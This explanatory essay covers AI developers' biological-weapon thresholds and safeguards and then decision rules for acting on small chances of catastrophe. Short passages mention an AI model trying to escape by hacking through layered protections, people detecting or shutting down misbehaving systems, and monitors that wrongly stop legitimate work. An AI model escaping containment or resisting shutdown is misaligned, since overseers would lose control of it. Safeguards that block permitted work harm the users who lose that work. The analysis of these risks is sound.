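Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with new ones. For known weapons, Anthropic has acted much as OpenAI did. In 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help, and it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to its *System card* (2025). In 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2, and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections.

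Anthropic seems to require more evidence before it treats a model as having crossed CB-2. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A company that asked only whether it could rule out CB-2 would probably have had to treat Mythos 5 as having crossed it.

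The definition of CB-2 has changed too. It used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Now a model crosses the threshold if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up a moderately resourced team without replacing any specialist could plausibly meet the old definition and not the new one. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic's conclusion depends on tests that take a lot of human work. Such tests are hard to repeat for every new model.

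Anthropic has also moved from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall assessments of risk, as the third-party summary *RSP Evaluations* explains. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from eight claims about misaligned models, including that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. An overall assessment can use evidence that a yes-or-no threshold ignores, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has followed its own rules.

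### 153 novices in a laboratory

The High and CB-1 thresholds concern how much a model helps people, but developers mostly test models by asking them questions, with mixed results. In OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, every model beat the typical expert at troubleshooting virology experiments but did worse than the typical expert at finding errors in published laboratory procedures. Neither result shows whether an untrained person with a model could do the physical laboratory work.

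Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stand in for part of the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Few people completed the core sequence of tasks. The completion rates were 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group, consistent with 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76.

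So few participants finished that the trial can't rule out a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, AI could have lowered the completion rate or nearly doubled it. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for individual tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied novices' success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

A small advantage on each task can compound over a sequence. If the same ratio applied to three tasks, the chance of finishing all three would be 2.7 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.4 to 18 times. Using the upper limit three times is valid because the calculation assumes a single unknown ratio for all three tasks. But the trial also counted finishers directly, and 18 times the 6.6% who finished without AI is more than 100%, so the top of that range can't be right.

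This is good evidence about one link in the chain. In mid-2025, access to AI did not turn many untrained people into competent virologists, regardless of how the models scored on written tests. It is much weaker evidence about experts, who already have the practical skills and may need only the knowledge that a model can supply. It also doesn't cover the models of 2026, or novices with more practice using AI. OpenAI's High threshold is also defined relative to the tools available in 2021, not the internet in 2025.

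The trial suggests that ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards may have been unnecessary when OpenAI introduced them. But OpenAI had to decide in July 2025, seven months before the results came out.

### Needless safeguards and late ones

Safeguards have drawbacks even when they work. Constantin puts the extra computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI had warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and slow, pause or stop it.

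Some mistakes are unavoidable, because attacks are rare. Suppose that one task in 100,000 is an attack, and that a monitor catches 90% of attacks but wrongly stops one legitimate task in 1,000. Out of 10 million tasks, it stops 90 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate tasks, so more than 99% of the tasks it stops are harmless. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes passing suspicious requests to a less capable model instead of stopping them, and the company expects this to affect very little of its traffic.

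Restrictions can also make people less safe. Defenders can use the same skills that let Astra attack a browser to find and repair the browser's flaws, but OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. If the restriction delays more repairs than attacks, it does harm, much as tests for the worst reactor accident wore out emergency generators.

Acting too late can be worse, and it can happen even when a safeguard is ready. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Assessing a model's abilities correctly doesn't help if the safeguards are off where people use it.

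The main argument for acting early is that a company can usually undo excessive caution, but nobody can take back a weapon design once an attacker has it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic later cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The argument is strongest for safeguards that impose little burden and for irreversible harms. It is weaker for long delays, because competitors may carry on without comparable precautions. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI still protects its own model better than the competitor does.

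Caution also loses some of its value if a company assumes that every new model is High, because no one can then use the label to decide which models to worry about.

### Asking for proof of safety

Since the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI has put more of the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It acknowledges that this slows its releases.

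OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can limit the harm. This works only if the layers don't share a weakness. A model that tries to escape and is good at hacking could defeat several at once. OpenAI tries to find such weaknesses by having teams of its strongest models attack the system that contains them.

In December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026). OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits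 that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Better reasoning could therefore give a model a dangerous new ability while it stayed within a perplexity limit, and only the other tests could catch this.

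## The one-percent doctrine and other rules for acting on small chances

An AI developer that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger is acting without knowing how likely that danger is. The American government faced the same difficulty in November 2001. The director of the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, in Afghanistan shortly before the attacks of 11 September. The CIA feared that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon.

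The journalist Ron Suskind describes Cheney's response in his book *The One Percent Doctrine*, which he read from on PBS NewsHour. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the fear was right, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that the issue was the response and not the analysis, so he meant that the government should act as if the probability were 100%, not that it really was.

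The one-percent doctrine leaves out the harm done by the response. Suppose a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people, and a war would certainly prevent it but kill 20,000. If the attack is certain, the war saves a net 80,000 lives. If the attack has a 1% chance, the war still kills 20,000 people but prevents only 1,000 deaths on average.

Jeremy Waldron discusses the invasion of Iraq in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, his London Review of Books piece on a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Some officials sincerely thought Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction, and Waldron supposes they would have put the chance at one in three or one in five, far above Cheney's one-percent threshold. Iraq had no such weapons, and the war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis. It also tied up so much of the American army that the United States couldn't have acted on the doctrine anywhere else.

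No government could follow the one-percent doctrine consistently, because far too many threats have a 1% chance in somebody's opinion. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration didn't treat all of them as certainties. The mathematician John Allen Paulos imagines a man in a bar who gets a hard stare from a stranger, thinks there is a 1% chance that the stranger will shoot him, and shoots first (Paulos (2006), in *Who's Counting*). If the stranger follows the same rule, he now has an even better reason to shoot. Paulos adds that 1% can be too high a threshold, since people get vaccinated against diseases they have much less than a 1% chance of catching.

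A 1% chance of a nuclear attack on a city still justifies a great deal of effort, even when the evidence is weak. Questioning the scientists and searching for stolen material would make sense whether the chance was 1% or 100%. The doctrine fails when the response is very harmful.

### Four rules and one table of payoffs

Suppose a government has to decide about a new technology that is probably useful but might be disastrous. Each payoff in this invented table measures how much better or worse off people would be than they are today.

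| Option | If the technology is safe | If it is dangerous | Average at a 1% chance of danger | Average at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +100 | −1,000 | +89 | +45 |
| Go ahead with safeguards | +80 | −200 | +77 | +66 |
| Ban it | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The averages are expected values, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, going ahead at a 1% chance of danger gives 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. A government that maximises expected value goes ahead without safeguards if the chance of danger is below about 2.4%, uses safeguards between 2.4% and 36%, and bans the technology above 36%.

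Under maximin, the government chooses the option with the best worst outcome. Here that is the ban, at −20, whether the chance of danger is 90% or one in a billion. The one-percent doctrine also leads to a ban once the chance reaches 1%, because it ignores the column for a safe technology. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simple example of how odd maximin can be. One option yields 7 or 6, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

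The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under four conditions:

1. Nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, or any such figure would be extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

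He calls this the core precautionary principle, and thinks it explains why people buy insurance. In the invented case, a government that knows the chance of danger is 1% can't use the principle to justify a ban. If the chance is unknown, whether the principle justifies a ban depends on how bad −200 is. People might risk a deep recession for a technology that would probably make them much better off, but they might not risk a famine. Gardiner makes a similar point about climate change, where he thinks people disagree mainly about whether the principle's conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* objects that no single rule can capture what careful people do, and offers a collection of practices from navigation instead.

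Sunstein wants governments to count the harm that precautions do. A regulator who delays a new drug to test it for rare side effects also leaves patients with the disease for longer. Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* argues that a strict precautionary principle therefore forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposes a narrow principle for the most serious risks and close attention to costs and benefits. He rejects the one-percent doctrine. According to City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he argues that closing America's borders to keep out a smuggled bomb could itself kill thousands by making the world poorer. But he accepts that acting on the worst case sometimes makes sense, particularly when nobody can know its probability.

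At a 1% chance of danger, Sunstein's approach would probably favour the safeguards. They lower expected value by about 12 points but reduce the worst loss from 1,000 to 200, which looks like a reasonable margin of safety. A ban would lower expected value by 109 points.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends an intermediate margin, which gives bad outcomes extra weight but not all the weight. Suppose the government counts a 1% chance of danger as if it were 3%. Going ahead then scores 67 and the safeguards score 72, so the government pays for the safeguards but still doesn't consider a ban.

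### If the remedy might be the catastrophe

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson criticised a simpler rule, which says that we should take precautions against any activity that could lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the catastrophe is. He objected that the precautions could also lead to catastrophe.

Suppose someone points out that a terrible plague might come, and that only the new technology could stop it. In that case, going ahead is worth +300, with or without safeguards, and the ban is worth −1,000. The worst outcome of the ban is now as bad as the worst outcome of going ahead without safeguards, so maximin now favors going ahead with safeguards over the ban. The answer changed without any evidence about plagues, and it could change again if someone else imagined a way for the safeguards to backfire.

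Manson compares the rule to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. But for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe something only to avoid harm.

The usual reply is to ignore catastrophes that are merely imaginable. Hopster argues that a scenario should reach a minimum level of plausibility before anyone takes precautions against it, and Gardiner's fourth condition serves the same purpose. The philosopher David Resnik would ask for scientific arguments, such as a precedent or a good fit with what we already know. A threat can pass this test and still be very improbable.

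Such a test rules out the God who punishes cautious believers, but not every danger on the other side. For example, a ban on advanced AI might drive the work into secret laboratories with poor safeguards, which is at least as plausible as many of the dangers the ban is meant to prevent. When both the activity and the remedy could plausibly end in catastrophe, the government has to compare how likely each catastrophe is, and a worst-case chain can't provide that comparison because it covers only one side.

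### Pascal's mugging

Expected-value reasoning can also fail when the outcomes are imaginary. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward the next day. Yudkowsky had already named this problem Pascal's mugging. Suppose Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in a quadrillion, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected value of the offer is 1,000 happy days, which are worth far more than a wallet. If Pascal lowers his estimate of the chance, the mugger can make up for it by promising more days.

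Pascal might answer that a bigger promise is less believable. If the probability that the mugger will deliver falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Or he might say there is a limit to how good any outcome can be.

He could also ignore very small probabilities. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested a threshold of about one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton about one in two quadrillion. But the effect of a threshold depends on how finely someone divides the danger. Twenty thousand separate dangers, each with a chance of one in two million, together carry a risk of about 1%, and someone following Borel's rule would ignore all of them.

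None of this helps much against an argument that puts the risk at 1% or 5%, because those probabilities aren't tiny. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, yet wearing a seat belt isn't considered fanatical. Carlsmith's 5% is 50,000 times as large. If there is a 5% chance that all 8 billion people alive today die, the expected death toll is 400 million, without counting any future generations. A critic can still argue from the evidence that 5% is far too high.

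But a high risk doesn't guarantee that anyone can reduce it. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If everyone would otherwise have died, that saves 80,000 people on average, at $12,500 each. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $1,000 donation has only a 1 in 100 billion chance of making the difference. If every such donor applied Borel's threshold, none would give, although their combined chance is ten times the threshold. It makes more sense to apply any threshold to the whole effort.

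### Thorstad's complaint

The 1 in 100,000 figure is a judgement, as are most of the probabilities in these arguments. David Thorstad, whose own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises multiply to 1 in 5 million, complains that people assign substantial probabilities to very strong claims without arguing for them.

One of his targets is the claim that we live in a "time of perils". In its strong form, the claim is that the risk of existential catastrophe is perhaps 20% this century, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or longer. This affects how much humanity gains by surviving the present century. Humanity would last about 500 years on average at a constant risk of 20% per century, and about 5 million years at a constant 0.002%.

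The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a very long future for humanity doesn't have to be probable to matter. A 1% chance of surviving for 5 million years adds 50,000 years to humanity's expected survival time, a hundred times the 500 years it would otherwise be.

Thorstad asks where the 1% comes from. Anyone can invent an extreme future, such as one in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would put the probability of that one below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At most a hundred mutually exclusive futures can each have a 1% chance. He also warns against assigning 1% repeatedly in the same argument. A defender may give 1% to the time of perils, another 1% to an enormous future population, and so on. After five such steps, the combined probability is one in 10 billion.

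But these claims aren't independent, so Thorstad's sceptical argument can also involve the multiple-stage fallacy. A civilisation that has reduced its risk 10,000-fold would presumably have better technology than ours, which would make it more likely to support an enormous population.

Chappell says he used the 1% figure only to illustrate how expected value works. Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and Chappell replies that this isn't enough to dismiss it, because the argument fails only if the hypothesis has a negligible probability of being true. He also thinks people reasonably start from different views about what is implausible, so neither side can treat its own view as the default and demand that the other prove it wrong.

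Both are partly right. The future with the carols deserves a tiny probability because it is one of countless equally arbitrary futures, and nobody would work towards it. People want to avoid disasters, so a lasting fall in risk isn't arbitrary in the same way. But the claim that risk will stay below 0.002% per century for a million years is much more specific than the claim that it will fall, and needs more evidence. Someone who gives the more specific claim a probability of one in a trillion also needs evidence, and has to allow for a mistake in their own reasoning, as the physicists who assessed particle colliders had to.

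### How much risk is faster growth worth?

People who agree on the probability of catastrophe may still disagree about how much risk to accept. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk an imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept. The planner chooses between two futures. Without transformative AI, which could do all economically valuable work, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and there is no risk of extinction. With it, there is a probability p that everyone dies at once, and otherwise consumption grows by 30% a year forever.

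Let W₀ be total welfare without AI and W₁ total welfare with AI that turns out to be safe, in both cases counting future welfare for less the later it comes. Extinction has a value of zero. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, so

highest tolerable risk = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

Welfare at any moment depends on consumption C, measured as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

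Here θ is the planner's aversion to risk. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and welfare can grow without limit. When θ is above 1, welfare cannot exceed 1 ÷ (θ − 1), however rich people become.

The middle column shows the published results for a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year. The last column changes one assumption, explained below.

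| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest tolerable risk of extinction | With a higher minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

(The paper's text misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%.)

The results depend heavily on θ. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1 because most studies of individual behavior support one, and they conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. They also admit that nobody knows whether a number estimated from ordinary financial choices applies to human extinction. The decision may also fall to a few politicians and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks.

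The minimum level of consumption also matters, though it is easier to miss. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, so for someone who consumes $47,000 a year, the minimum would be $1 a year. When θ is 2, that person already has 99.998% of the greatest possible welfare, so growth can add almost nothing to the welfare that extinction would eliminate. The last column instead uses a minimum of $1,000 a year, which leaves more room for growth to raise welfare. The tolerable risk is then 32 times as high when θ is 1.5 and about 1,000 times as high when it is 2.

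The growth rate matters much less. With θ at 1.5, raising growth from 30% to 40% a year moves the tolerable risk only from 0.28% to 0.30%. Timing matters more because the planner discounts future welfare. The same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took control, since welfare that far ahead counts only about 0.3% as much as welfare today.

If APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, Carlsmith's estimates for his remaining premises multiply to a 9.9% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, and the superforecasters' estimates multiply to 0.29%. A planner with θ at 1.5 and the published minimum would reject both risks, though the superforecasters' figure is only just above the limit. With a minimum of $1,000, the planner would easily accept the superforecasters' risk and narrowly reject Carlsmith's. An assumption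 about the cost of staying alive can therefore change the decision as much as a large disagreement about AI.

### Which premise to investigate first

A planner can also wait and learn more before choosing. The value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves the expected result. It is zero if no possible answer would change the decision.

At a 5% chance of danger, the best choice in the table of payoffs is to use the safeguards, which gives an average payoff of 66. If research could show for certain whether the technology is dangerous, the government would go ahead in the 95% of cases where it is safe and ban it in the other 5%. The average payoff would then be 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 20 = 94, so the research is worth up to 94 − 66 = 28 points.

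Usually nobody can settle the whole question at once. Suppose the technology is dangerous only if three independent premises are all true, and their probabilities are 98%, 51% and 10%. The chance that it is dangerous is then about 5%. Suppose also that research can settle one of the premises.

| Probability of the premise | Chance of danger if it is true | Best choice if it is true | Value of finding out |
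|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5.1% | Safeguards | 0.4 |
| 51% | 9.8% | Safeguards | 9.8 |
| 10% | 50% | Ban | 22 |

If any premise turns out to be false, the technology is safe and the government can drop the safeguards, a gain of 20 points. The most doubtful premise is the most likely to produce that gain, because it is the most likely to be false. It is also the only one that would justify a ban if it proved true. Collecting more evidence for the premise at 98% would strengthen the argument for danger but would hardly ever change the decision.

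The ranking also depends on how hard each question is to answer. If settling the most doubtful premise would take 20 years, or would require building the dangerous technology, the government might do better to start with the premise at 51%. And if the technology is safe, people go without its benefits during the delay.

Under the one-percent doctrine, research has almost no value because it changes the response only if it shows that the chance is below 1%. Paulos imagines a doctor who sees a woman with a sore throat and fatigue, thinks there is at least a 1% chance of cancer, and orders chemotherapy because more tests would take too long. The tests would cost little and would probably spare her the treatment.

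On AI risk, Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most over whether people would regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster, so answering that question would bring their overall estimates closer together than resolving any other premise. Nobody can safely test this at full scale, but researchers can test smaller parts of the question, such as how quickly people detect a misbehaving system, whether they can shut down all its copies, and whether other AI systems help or hinder them.
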